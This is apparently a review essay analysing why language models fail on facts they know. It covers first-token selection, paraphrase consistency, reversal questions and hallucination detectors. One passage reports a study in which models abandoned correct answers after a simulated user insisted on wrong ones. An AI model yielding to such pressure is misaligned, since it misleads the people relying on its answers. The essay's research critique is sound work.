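Among the strict selection failures, larger instruction-tuned models put more probability on the wrong token. The average probability rose from 0.33 in the 1B Llama model to 0.49 in the 70B version, and from 0.31 to 0.57 across the Qwen models. It stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 in the Llama base models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, rather than size alone, makes models concentrate more probability on one answer, whether right or wrong.

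The Llama comparison supports this well. The Qwen comparison is weaker because the 72B model belongs to an earlier generation than the others and three of the base models had only 9 to 34 selection failures each. Those three also tend to begin their responses with blank lines, so the first token may be a poor indicator of their answer.

Instruction tuning doesn't explain why commitment failures make up a larger share of errors in larger models. In the Llama base models, that share rose from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion. In the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, it was 42%, slightly higher than in the instruction-tuned version.

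The Saint Basil's example is also less typical than it looks. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, a single token usually held about 99% of the right answer's probability in these failures, so combining it with the other right starts added little. The wrong token was typically 1.45 times as probable as all the right starts combined. Changing the decoding rule to group tokens that seemed to begin the same answer corrected just 2.4% of the strict selection failures in this model and 5.7% in its base version.

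Yeom and colleagues compared these failures with correct answers that also had a P_mass of at least 0.2. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable right token averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. They describe the two groups as having matched support and attribute the difference to how the probability was distributed. But their appendix gives a total P_mass of about 0.26 for the failures and 0.79 for the correct answers, so the right answer had much less support in the failures. In most strict selection failures in larger models, one wrong answer seems to have been simply stronger than the right one, which is also compatible with wrong retrieval.

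### Right answers in the middle layers

An answer that was prominent earlier and then faded doesn't show up in the output. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such answers in a separate study also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places. They compared the first token of the right answer with up to eight decoys, the first tokens of answers to other questions about the same relation. Jiang and colleagues' top-five figures had no such comparison.

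The right token passed if its best score in the middle layers was higher than every decoy's. It passed in 23–42% of the errors with the logit lens, 33–43% with a version of the tuned lens and 27–31% with a trained probe. By chance, a token would beat eight equally likely decoys about one time in nine, and a control probe trained on random labels flagged 10–15%. The right answer was therefore detectable in the middle layers more often than chance would predict, but it passed with all three methods in only 10–16% of the errors.

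Passing the test doesn't mean the right token was a leading candidate, because the decoys may not have included the wrong answer the model eventually gave. Ruscio and Thompson also tried to bring out the right answer by editing the final hidden state so that its support for the right token matched the level typical of the model's correct answers. Among errors where the right token trailed by a similar margin, the edit worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often when the lens had found that token in the middle layers.

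Across all the errors, the edit made the right token win in 83–92% of cases. This is weak evidence of what the model had stored, because the edit pushed directly towards the right token. The rate at which the model then completed a right answer is more informative. It did so in only 31–38% of the errors, so in most of them a correct start wasn't enough.

### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues tested the same thing without altering any hidden state. They started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let greedy decoding continue. If the answer was "Leonardo da Vinci", the reply might begin with "Leon". They used 16 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

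On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, or between 40% and 49% if the three weakest models are excluded. Larger models made fewer errors, but outside those three the cue corrected a similar proportion of them. It also made some correct answers wrong, from 4% in the strongest models to 37% in the weakest. Of the errors that a prefix corrected in Llama-3.1-8B, more than half needed only the first token.

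The start of an answer is also where the model is most uncertain. The researchers measured this by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over all tokens v

Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy peaked at the first answer token, where it separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer. Across the 16 models, the AUROC of first-token entropy ranged from 0.63 to 0.83. Gabriel and Wang averaged 0.82 with a similar measure on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Much of the choice between answers evidently happens at the first token, but high entropy there could mean that several stored answers are competing or that the model is guessing.

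Sok and colleagues ranked all tokens by probability before giving the cue, to see how far the start of the right answer was from being the most probable. The results are averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Share of these that the cue corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2nd to 5th | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6th to 50th | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51st to 1,000th | 27.4% | 37.5% |
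| Below 1,000th | 13.6% | 30.3% |

Errors where the right first token ranked second to fifth are good candidates for selection failure, and the cue corrected about two thirds of them. But they account for only about a third of all corrections. Most corrections came from errors where the right first token ranked sixth or lower, and the cue corrected nearly a third even of the errors where that token ranked below 1,000th. Either the model had stored many answers whose first token it couldn't produce on its own, or the first token helped it guess answers it hadn't stored.

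### Whether the first token gives the answer away

The first token may correct an error simply because it is a clue, as "Eu" is to "Europe". Sok and colleagues use the example of the host city of the 1900 Olympics, which was Paris. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 3% and all other answers beginning with "P" a total of 1%. Once "P" is fixed, the probability of Paris becomes

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75%

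and greedy decoding will produce it. The original 3% could come from a weakly recalled fact, or from the general prominence of Paris as a host for international events.

The cue helps more when the first token carries more information. On translated questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 24 points in English but only 16 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Longer first tokens also helped more within English.

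Some of the controls rule out simpler explanations but don't resolve this objection. A generic opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed accuracy by less than one point, so starting the reply for the model has little effect on its own. A plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models, but one would expect a misleading hint to do this whether or not the model had stored the answer.

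Sok and colleagues also checked whether the cue helped most when only one answer in the dataset began with that token, and found that it didn't. When the right first token was missing from the model's own candidates, the cue's advantage over trying those candidates was generally larger for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers. But a token that begins twenty answers in the dataset can still fit only one answer to a particular question, just as few of the names beginning with "P" belong to cities that have hosted the Olympics.

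The crossed-cue control is a better test. It pairs questions that ask for the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and swaps the first tokens of their answers. Each token is the right start for one question and a wrong start for the other, which cancels out any tendency of the token to produce confident continuations. The main analysis includes only cases where the model originally gave the two starts similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7, and where the right start was not among its leading candidates.

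The right and wrong starts changed the model's answer about equally often (74% and 78% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B). But the continuation had lower entropy after the right start than after the wrong one in 67% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 65% for the 70B version, 64% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 60% for Gemma-3-12B. These figures should be near 50% if the starts supplied only a letter or two and an answer type.

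The preference is real but modest. Imagine that the model always favours the right start for some fraction r of the questions and is equally likely to favour either start for the rest. Then

r + (1 − r) / 2 = 0.67

gives r ≈ 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the same calculation gives 0.20 for Gemma. On this reading, the control shows some knowledge of the answer in a fifth to a third of these cases.

Even that may be too generous, because "person" includes both composers and footballers, and a token from a footballer's name may be a poor fit for a question about a symphony. The model could then continue a composer's name more confidently without knowing who wrote the piece. Using narrower types reduced the preference only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, so poor fit probably isn't the main explanation. But even a well-matched wrong token may not begin any plausible answer to the question, while the right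 token always does.

### The overlap with sampled reasoning

A second reply to the objection comes from testing the models without the cue. Sok and colleagues had two Llama models reason step by step and sampled 16 answers to each question. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one sample was right on 77% of the questions where the cue had corrected an error, compared with 59% of all the questions the model had got wrong. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue therefore tends to correct errors on questions that the model can also answer without it.

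Sok and colleagues treat one right answer in 16 attempts as evidence that the model has stored the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues tested storage with passages and without thinking, and required most answers to be right. One right answer in 16 is a much easier standard to meet, because a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would get at least one right about 81% of the time.

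Some overlap would also appear if certain questions were easier to guess, with or without a cue. The result makes recall a more plausible explanation for many of the corrections, but it doesn't establish how many.

### Selection failure or failed recall

To divide the errors more precisely, Sok and colleagues listed each model's candidates for the first token, from most to least probable, until the list covered 95% of the probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list contained a possible start of the right answer in 43% of errors. Combining this figure with the correction rates gives the following shares of all the model's errors.

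| | Right start among the candidates | Right start absent |
|---|---|---|
| Cue corrected the error | 23% | 23% |
| Cue did not correct the error | 20% | 34% |

The first 23% fit selection failure best, because the model had the right start as an option and could finish the answer, but began with something else. The 23% in the next column fit failed recall better, because the model could finish the answer but would hardly ever have begun it. A lucky guess from the cue is also most likely in this group, so some of these errors may concern facts that the model never stored. The same split in the 70B model gives about 21% and 26%.

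How many errors count as selection failures depends heavily on how we define a leading candidate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figure could rise to 43% if the right answer could be anywhere on the list of tokens that covers 95% of the probability. But when a model is unsure, that list can contain dozens of tokens, and one near the bottom is hardly a leading candidate. Requiring second to fifth place would give about 22% on average across the 16 models. Yeom and colleagues' strict measure, which requires a probability of 0.2, gives 9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

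The boundary is uncertain in the other direction too. When the main name's first token was absent from the list, one of Llama-3.1-8B's other candidates still led to a right answer in 25% of cases, probably often through a different accepted name. The list also describes only the model's output, so some errors in the second column could be selection failures in which the right answer ranked first in a middle layer and later layers suppressed it.

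A better way of choosing between candidates would not necessarily correct the first group either. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B begin each answer with each of 36 letters and digits. At least one of the resulting answers was right for 64% of the questions, but picking the one with the highest probability improved accuracy by only about 2 points, from a baseline of 50%. When the model's original first character was wrong, it continued the right one more confidently than a typical alternative in 83% of cases, but more confidently than its own wrong choice in only 40%. In most of these errors, the model was still more confident in the wrong answer after both answers had been written out.

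These shares cover all errors, because neither team first checked that the model could answer the question correctly under another prompt. They would probably be higher for known facts alone. The cue corrected 60% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors where sampled reasoning had also reached the right answer, and 27% of the rest. Sok and colleagues don't report how often the right start was among the model's candidates in the first group, which would compare selection failure with failed recall more directly.

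## What rephrasing the question shows

Jiang and colleagues asked Llama-2 about Isaac Barrow's field in different words, and it answered "mathematics" to one prompt and "not clear" to another. Researchers often use such pairs as evidence that a model knows a fact it got wrong. But a changed answer doesn't show what caused the error, because failed recall, wrong retrieval and guessing can all make an answer depend on the wording.

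### How often the answer changes

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement of how consistently models answer when a question is reworded, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both be completed with "Showtime". They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a missing word rather than continue a text. A relation with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wordings for each fact. The consistency rate is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both wordings, right or wrong.

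The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer in 61.1% of pairs of wordings. Nine wordings make 36 pairs, so just two answers that differ from the other seven bring agreement down to about 60%. Still, BERT-large answered 65.7% of the facts correctly under at least one wording but only 29.5% under every wording, so its success depended on the wording for more than a third of the facts.

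A model can also be consistent without knowing the facts. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would be perfectly consistent and right about 23% of the time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested newer models on multiple-choice questions and found that only a minority of them consistently chose the same option under six wordings of a question. Those that did often had low accuracy.

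Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on questions with free-form answers. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. The models decoded deterministically, so random sampling can't explain changes in their answers. The team labeled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the label for the original wording with the most common label across all the wordings. The table shows results for four of the models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, as percentages of questions.

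| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, by majority of wordings | Original and majority labels differ | At least two labels across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 47.2 |

Many of these changes don't involve a right answer. Qwen3-1.7B was right on about 1% of the questions, so changes to or from a right answer can account for at most 1.7 of its 21.8 points. The other 20 points must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1 was right much more often, so more of its changes could involve right answers, but the 13.9% doesn't show how many. A few changes may also come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators judged that 92–98% of the pairs they checked had exactly the same meaning.

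The newest models in this study are GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Larger Qwen models were more consistent on average across the study's four benchmarks, two of which tested mathematics. Reasoning also improved consistency. Today's leading models may therefore change their answers less often, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Three explanations for a changed answer

When a model answers a question correctly but gets a paraphrase wrong, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats this as a sign that the model may have the knowledge but can't use it reliably. Faghih and colleagues draw much the same conclusion when a model answers at least one paraphrase correctly. Under this failed-recall explanation, the model has stored the fact but retrieves it only for some wordings of the question.

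The model could also be guessing. If it has no stored answer, any change in the prompt may produce a different guess, and one of the guesses may be right.

A third possibility is that the wording suggests another relation. Suppose a researcher uses the prompt "Vinnie Jones plays as" to ask for the position of Jones, a footballer who later became an actor. The intended answer is "midfielder", but the model could instead name a film character. That would be wrong retrieval caused by the wording.

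These explanations predict different results if a researcher samples many answers to each of several wordings of a question. Greedy decoding wouldn't work because it repeats the same error every time, whatever the cause.

| Explanation | Repeated answers to one failing wording | Answers to other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Failed recall alone | Non-answers, or stock replies that would suit almost any subject | Reliably right under some wordings |
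| Guessing | Scattered wrong answers, with an occasional right one | Still scattered, with no wording reliably right |
| The wording suggests another relation | The same wrong entity, linked to the subject | The wrong entity disappears when the wording excludes the other relation |

The scatter is easy to measure. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, the chance that two samples agree is

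agreement = Σ pᵢ², summed over all answers i

Five equally likely answers give an agreement of 20%. One answer with a probability of 90% gives at least 81%.

These patterns do not always identify the cause. A model may default to one guess, such as "Africa" for any unfamiliar country, which would produce the same wrong entity every time. Asking about other subjects would reveal the default, because the same answer would keep appearing. A repeated wrong entity may also come from an association strong enough to produce it even when the wording is clear. In that case the error is still wrong retrieval, but the wording didn't cause it.

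### What the wrong answers look like

Many consistency studies can't test these predictions because they don't compare wrong answers with each other. Faghih and colleagues give every wrong answer to a factual question the same label. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares a model's answer to a question asked alone with its answer to the same question inside a longer query. It counts the two as aligned when both are right or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ.

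ParaRel is more useful here because it compares the answers themselves, and Elazar and colleagues print some of the answers BERT-large gave. They let the model choose only from a list of possible objects for each relation, so it couldn't give a non-answer. Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, was born in Amsterdam, and BERT-large gave that answer after "was born in". It gave "Madagascar" after "is native to" and "Luxembourg" for the blank in "is a ...-born person". This looks like guessing, although "native to" often describes plants and animals, which may have made "Madagascar" more likely.

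The Nissan Livina Geniss, a car, is a better candidate for wrong retrieval. BERT-large predicted "Nissan" as the maker when the wording was "is produced by", but "Renault" for two wordings with "created by". Renault has a long-standing alliance with Nissan, so the model had probably stored a link between them. For Yahoo! Messenger, the model predicted "Microsoft" as the developer under all three wordings shown, although the product's name contains the right answer.

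Repetition was common in the full results too. For facts that BERT-large never got right, its answers agreed in 48.1% of pairs, compared with 65.2% for facts it got right at least once. Guessing evenly among ten candidates would have produced only 10% agreement. Some of the repeated errors may come from associations with the subject and others from a default answer for the relation, but the agreement rate can't separate the two.

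BERT-large gave different answers in 21% of pairs even when the two patterns had the same vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order. A change of tense seldom suggests a different relation, so failed recall or guessing probably explains most of these cases.

Non-answers in newer models offer a partial test of failed recall. Faghih and colleagues asked models to paraphrase each question before answering it. If non-answers usually occurred because the wording failed to retrieve a stored fact, paraphrasing should have turned many of them into right answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, non-answers fell by 32 percentage points, but right answers rose by only 3 points and wrong answers by 29. Qwen3-8B showed almost the same pattern. Either these models hadn't stored most of the missing answers, or rewording didn't help to retrieve them. GPT-4.1 initially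 had far fewer non-answers. They fell by 2.6 points and right answers rose by 2.4, which fits failed recall much better, although the change is small.

### Why equal averages can hide changes

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in the 13 models they tested. Each of their questions has two versions, one close to the wording of the Wikipedia passage and one closer to what a user might type. A model passes a version if most of its gradable answers are right, and they compared how often each model passed the two versions. They did this for four pairs of question types, with and without thinking, and none of the 13 × 2 × 4 = 104 tests was significant after correction for the number of tests.

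This result concerns averages, and two wordings can have the same average while the model gets different facts right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two wordings and gets 700 right each time:

| | Right with wording B | Wrong with wording B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with wording A** | 600 | 100 |
| **Wrong with wording A** | 100 | 200 |

The averages are identical, but the wording decides the result for 200 facts. In the extreme case, where the model fails a completely different set of 300 questions each time, it would decide the result for 600. A test that pairs the answers to each fact may not reveal this either. McNemar's test, a standard choice for such data, uses the statistic

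χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of facts that change in each direction. With 100 changes each way, it is zero. GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA are a real example of changes that cancel out. Its accuracy differed by only 0.1 points between the original wording and the majority, but the label changed on 13.9% of the questions.

The correction for multiple tests also makes modest average differences hard to detect. If only one of the 104 comparisons reflected a real difference, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0001. Calderon and colleagues don't name the test they used. If it assumed the two sets of results were independent, a model that passed about 80% of the 2,150 questions would need a difference of roughly 5 percentage points to reach that threshold.

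Calderon and colleagues' result is still good evidence that neither style of question is much harder overall, so informal wording doesn't seem to prevent recall in general. It is also compatible with Jiang and colleagues' results for Llama-2, because Calderon and colleagues filtered their questions to remove ambiguity, whereas a prompt that ends in "It is" can continue in many ways.

Counting the facts that change would be more informative, but the count needs a baseline. A model with an even chance on each try passes a question about 36% of the time, so two sets of eight answers to the same wording would give different results in

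2 × 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 46%

of cases. Only changes beyond that baseline would show an effect of the wording.

### Asking the question in reverse

The direction of a question affects recall more clearly than its phrasing does. Where a direct question from Calderon and colleagues asks for the bassist of the band Love and Money, the reverse question names the bassist, Bobby Paterson, and asks for the band. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Recall was lower on reverse questions in 12 of the 13 models.

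Calderon and colleagues connect this to the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. They should have been harder in this format too if models stored the link in only one direction, which is one explanation for the curse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the association works in both directions but that models often fail to recall the answer in reverse.

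Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain this result, since random choices among four options would give at least five right answers out of eight only about 3% of the time. However, the options themselves could give the answer away. One reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that links Love and Money with Friends Again could choose correctly without knowing anything about Paterson. The multiple-choice results therefore show that models have useful information about the answer, but not always that they have the particular link being tested.

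The two questions also start from different names. The direct question about the bassist starts from the band, which has its own Wikipedia page, whereas the reverse question starts from Paterson, one of its members. If the model has stored less about Paterson than about the band, recall may be harder from his name. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people, but that comparison doesn't control for how familiar the starting name is.

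A model can also fail on a fact in only one direction, and it can be either one. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures to know a fact came from the reverse questions alone, and another 15–30% came from both directions. In the remaining 20–45% or so, the model failed only on the direct questions. The 9-point gap in GPT-5's averages is therefore the net result of failures in both directions. With thinking, the gap fell to 2 points.

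### Changing the text around the question

A model that answers a question correctly can also get it wrong when only the surrounding text changes. In a 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues produced HK+ errors this way, using four kinds of added text. The table shows how often their three models then gave wrong answers to questions they had reliably answered before.

| Added text | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
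|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A request for help, written in the style of an invented person | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| A story about two students, with typing errors | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Wrong answers to three other questions | 11–18% | 16–24% |

In the story, Alice is the smarter student and asks the questions, while Bob only has to pass the test. This text could lead a model to imitate a weak student, but the instruction to be factual, which should discourage that, produced almost as many errors. Part of the effect may come from the format, since the original prompt included three worked examples and the first three kinds of changed prompt included only one.

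Simhi and colleagues then added a sentence asking for factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts but at most about 3% of the errors on facts the model had never answered correctly. The contrast supports their division between the two groups. However, it doesn't show that the request for accuracy itself helped, because the model could already answer the questions in the first group under another prompt, and almost any change might have restored some of those answers. Between about half and nine tenths of the errors on known facts remained after the sentence was added, so most didn't depend on the prompt's exact wording.

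Conversation can have a much larger effect than rephrasing. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected facts that a model answered correctly for two wordings of the question, then had a simulated user insist on a plausible wrong answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the wrong answer for 300 of its 313 facts. When asked again in the same conversation, it gave the right answer for 24 of the 300, compared with 267 in a fresh conversation.

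The two follow-up questions were worded differently, so Dutta and colleagues repeated the comparison on 46 cases with identical final questions. Llama answered 16 correctly after the full conversation and 42 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement came before the final question, so the wrong answer had not replaced the stored fact. Other models recovered more easily. Qwen 3.5 4B gave the right answer in the same conversation for 93% of the facts on which it had given in.

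Of the five models' 126 replies after the full conversation, 68 were right, 36 were non-answers or hedged, 20 repeated the user's wrong answer and 2 gave a different wrong answer. One would expect few scattered guesses about facts the models had known in two wordings. But the repeated wrong answers came from the user, so this experiment doesn't show how often a model's own stored associations produce such errors.

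### Confident errors about known facts

A model that is guessing should usually be uncertain, so Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how certain models were when they got known facts wrong. They used the student story again, along with a request in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. Their three measures of certainty were the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers all have the same meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the threshold.

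High-certainty errors affected a small share of all known facts. With the child's request, Mistral-7B got 691 known TriviaQA facts wrong and 18,916 right, an error rate of 3.5%. About a fifth of those errors, or roughly 0.7% of the known facts, had a first-token probability above the threshold of 0.5. Across the models, datasets and prompts, the error rate ranged from about 2% to 20%. Multiplying the lowest error rate by the lowest share of high-certainty errors, and the highest by the highest, suggests that such errors affected somewhere between 0.2% and 8% of known facts.

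An answer can count as "certain" here even if its probability is fairly low. Two of the printed examples have first-token probabilities of only 0.31 and 0.42. In another, the instruction-tuned Mistral model first named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, then named J.K. Rowling with a probability of 0.99 when the child's request came before the question. Rowling is the author, so the model gave the answer to a different relation. The question hadn't changed, so an ambiguous verb can't explain the error. At that probability, almost every sampled answer would begin the same way, as expected if the cause is wrong retrieval.

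Some of the other examples may not be errors. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma-2-9B gave the standard term, "species richness", but the dataset expected "biodiversity". Its instruction-tuned version named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 series, but the dataset expected June Lockhart, who played it in the 1960s. Comparisons of spelling and synonyms had already removed 10–45% of the apparent errors, but they can't catch cases like these. Two of only six examples are doubtful, so the true rate of certain errors may be noticeably lower than the reported one.

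To check that certain errors weren't random, the team compared the questions that produced them under the two prompts. They used the Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, the similarity between the two sets of confident errors was 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. If the two sets were equally large, they would share about 44% of their questions. But the similarity was also 23% for the least confident errors, which means that much of the persistence wasn't specific to confident errors. The difference was clearer in the instruction-tuned version, with 36% for the most confident errors and 14% for the least confident. The comparison covers only which questions the model got wrong, not whether it gave the same wrong answer both times, which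 would be the better test of wrong retrieval.

### Which facts the studies leave out

The way researchers select known facts affects which explanation their results seem to favour. If a study counts a fact as known only when the model answers correctly at least once, it excludes any fact for which a wrong association overrides the right one under every wording, even if the model has stored that fact. BERT-large's answer of "Microsoft" for Yahoo! Messenger would be such a case if the other wordings produced the same answer.

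The effect can be large. Suppose a model has stored 1,000 facts and answers four wordings of each. For 800 facts, recall fails on 20% of wordings. For the other 200, a strong wrong association wins on 95% of wordings. If the results for different wordings are independent, the expected numbers of errors are

failed recall: 800 × 4 × 0.20 = 640

wrong association: 200 × 4 × 0.95 = 760

Wrong associations therefore cause 54% of all the errors. But a fact with a strong wrong association has only a 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% chance of producing at least one right answer, and the study removes every fact that never produces one. About 635 errors from failed recall remain, but only about 108 from wrong associations, so the share caused by wrong associations falls from 54% to 15% even though the model hasn't changed.

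Stricter tests of knowledge make this bias worse. Simhi and colleagues require six right answers out of six, which removes nearly every fact for which a wrong association is strong under the original prompt. Dutta and colleagues require right answers to two wordings of each question, and only between 1.5% and 20.9% of their 1,500 questions passed, depending on the model. The model probably didn't know many of the excluded facts, but the test would also exclude facts it had stored if it regularly retrieved a wrong answer instead.

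By contrast, studies that use a single template, such as Cheang and colleagues', can include facts the model always gets wrong because of a stronger, incorrect association, but they can't show that the model had stored the right answer.

Calderon and colleagues' encoding test partly avoids both problems. Because it uses the original passage, it can identify a stored fact even if the model gets every ordinary question about it wrong. It will still miss the fact if the model also gives the wrongly associated answer after the passage. The facts that GPT-5 had encoded but couldn't recall reliably even with thinking would be a good place to look for persistent wrong associations. The published analysis grades the answers to questions about these facts but doesn't compare the wrong answers with each other, so it can't show how many of the failures involve the same wrong entity each time.

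## What the cause of an error means for detecting it

Whether a model repeats the same wrong answer also matters for detection, because many detectors treat repetition as a sign that the model is right. A detector estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong without access to the right answer. It uses signs of error in the model's internal activity or replies, and these signs should differ by cause. The table shows the expected behavior of six signals.

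| Signal | Errors it should catch | Errors it should miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layer curve of the model's answer | Stock replies that early layers already favour | Wrong answers extracted from the subject in the middle layers, as right ones are |
| Hidden states, read by a probe | Answers that make little use of the subject | Answers that use the subject but give the wrong fact about it |
| Probability of the answer | Guesses and close contests | Wrong answers with a large lead |
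| Agreement among repeated answers | Guesses that vary from one attempt to the next | The same wrong answer every time, including a default guess |
| Agreement across wordings | Errors that depend on the wording | Wrong answers that win under every wording |
| Agreement with another model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that both models make |

Selection failures could produce either uncertain or confident answers. In the Saint Basil's Cathedral error, the wrong token had a probability of only 0.312, so repeated sampling would often produce the cathedral's name as well as Moscow. If the wrong answer were much more probable than the right one, the error would look like any other confident answer.

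### Layer curves and hidden states

Jiang and colleagues built a detector from the curves they had used to study known-fact hallucinations. It records the probability of the answer's first token at every layer, using the logit lens, the tuned lens or both. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, then labels the answer right or wrong. They trained it on 80% of the curves and tested it on the rest. For Llama-2-7B-chat, it was 83.9% accurate with the logit lens, 85.4% with the tuned lens and 87.9% with both. With both lenses, accuracy on three other models ranged from 82% to 88%.

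In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues tested several signals for detecting errors. They ran separate tests for associated errors, which depend strongly on the subject, and unassociated ones. For each kind, they trained probes on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors, then tested them on 200 of each. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B.

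| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal did much worse on associated errors. In Mistral-7B, the best probe's score fell from 0.92 to 0.63, and the score for token probability fell from 0.89 to 0.46.

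Page views scored 0.87 on unassociated errors, although they contain no information about how the model processed the question. The best probe scored only 0.06 higher. The probes may therefore largely be detecting whether the model is familiar with the person. Familiarity is useful for identifying guesses about obscure people, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one about someone as well known as Barack Obama.

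The score of 0.49 for token probability may partly reflect how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if blocking attention to the subject changed the output more than it did for the average right answer. A confident prediction has more room to change than one already spread over many tokens, so this threshold tends to select confident errors. The test compared these associated errors with all the right answers, including those below the threshold. Token probability might have scored somewhat higher or lower if the test had used only right answers above the threshold.

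### Why the two results differ

An accuracy of 88% and an AUROC of 0.69 aren't directly comparable because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the detector's threshold and on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 80% of the answers in a test are wrong, a detector that flags every answer is 80% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues don't report the mix in their test.

Cheang and colleagues give enough detail to convert their results to accuracy. When a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

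accuracy = (share of errors flagged + share of right answers accepted) / 2

At a threshold of 0.5, their last-token detector for Llama flagged 86.7% of unassociated errors and accepted 92.5% of right answers, for an accuracy of 90%. With associated errors, it flagged 60.1% of the errors and accepted 67.9% of right answers, for an accuracy of 64%. Jiang and colleagues' 88% is therefore close to what a probe achieves on unassociated errors.

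Their data probably contained many errors that were easy to detect. In their hand count, 95 of 204 errors were uncertain or irrelevant replies, which they counted as hallucinations. Stock replies such as "not clear" have distinctive curves, but they can't easily explain the whole result. If the test was balanced and the classifier did equally well on right and wrong answers, it flagged about 88% of errors. Even if it caught every uncertain or irrelevant reply, it must also have caught

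(0.88 − 0.47) / 0.53 ≈ 77%

of the answers that named the wrong thing.

Their way of choosing known facts also excludes cases where a wrong association determines the model's answer however the prompt is worded, but Cheang and colleagues' data can include them.

The random split may also have inflated the 88% figure. Jiang and colleagues wrote up to four prompts per relation and shuffled all the curves before splitting them. Two prompts that both led Llama to output mathematics as Isaac Barrow's field could produce very similar curves, one in the training data and the other in the test data. Jiang and colleagues call their classifier linear, which would limit how much it could gain from such near-duplicates. But they also say they used the default settings of the SVC class in scikit-learn, a Python library, and those settings produce a nonlinear classifier. Keeping all prompts about a triple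 on the same side of the split would remove this problem. Keeping whole relations together would also show whether the classifier had learned to recognise particular prompt endings, such as "It is".

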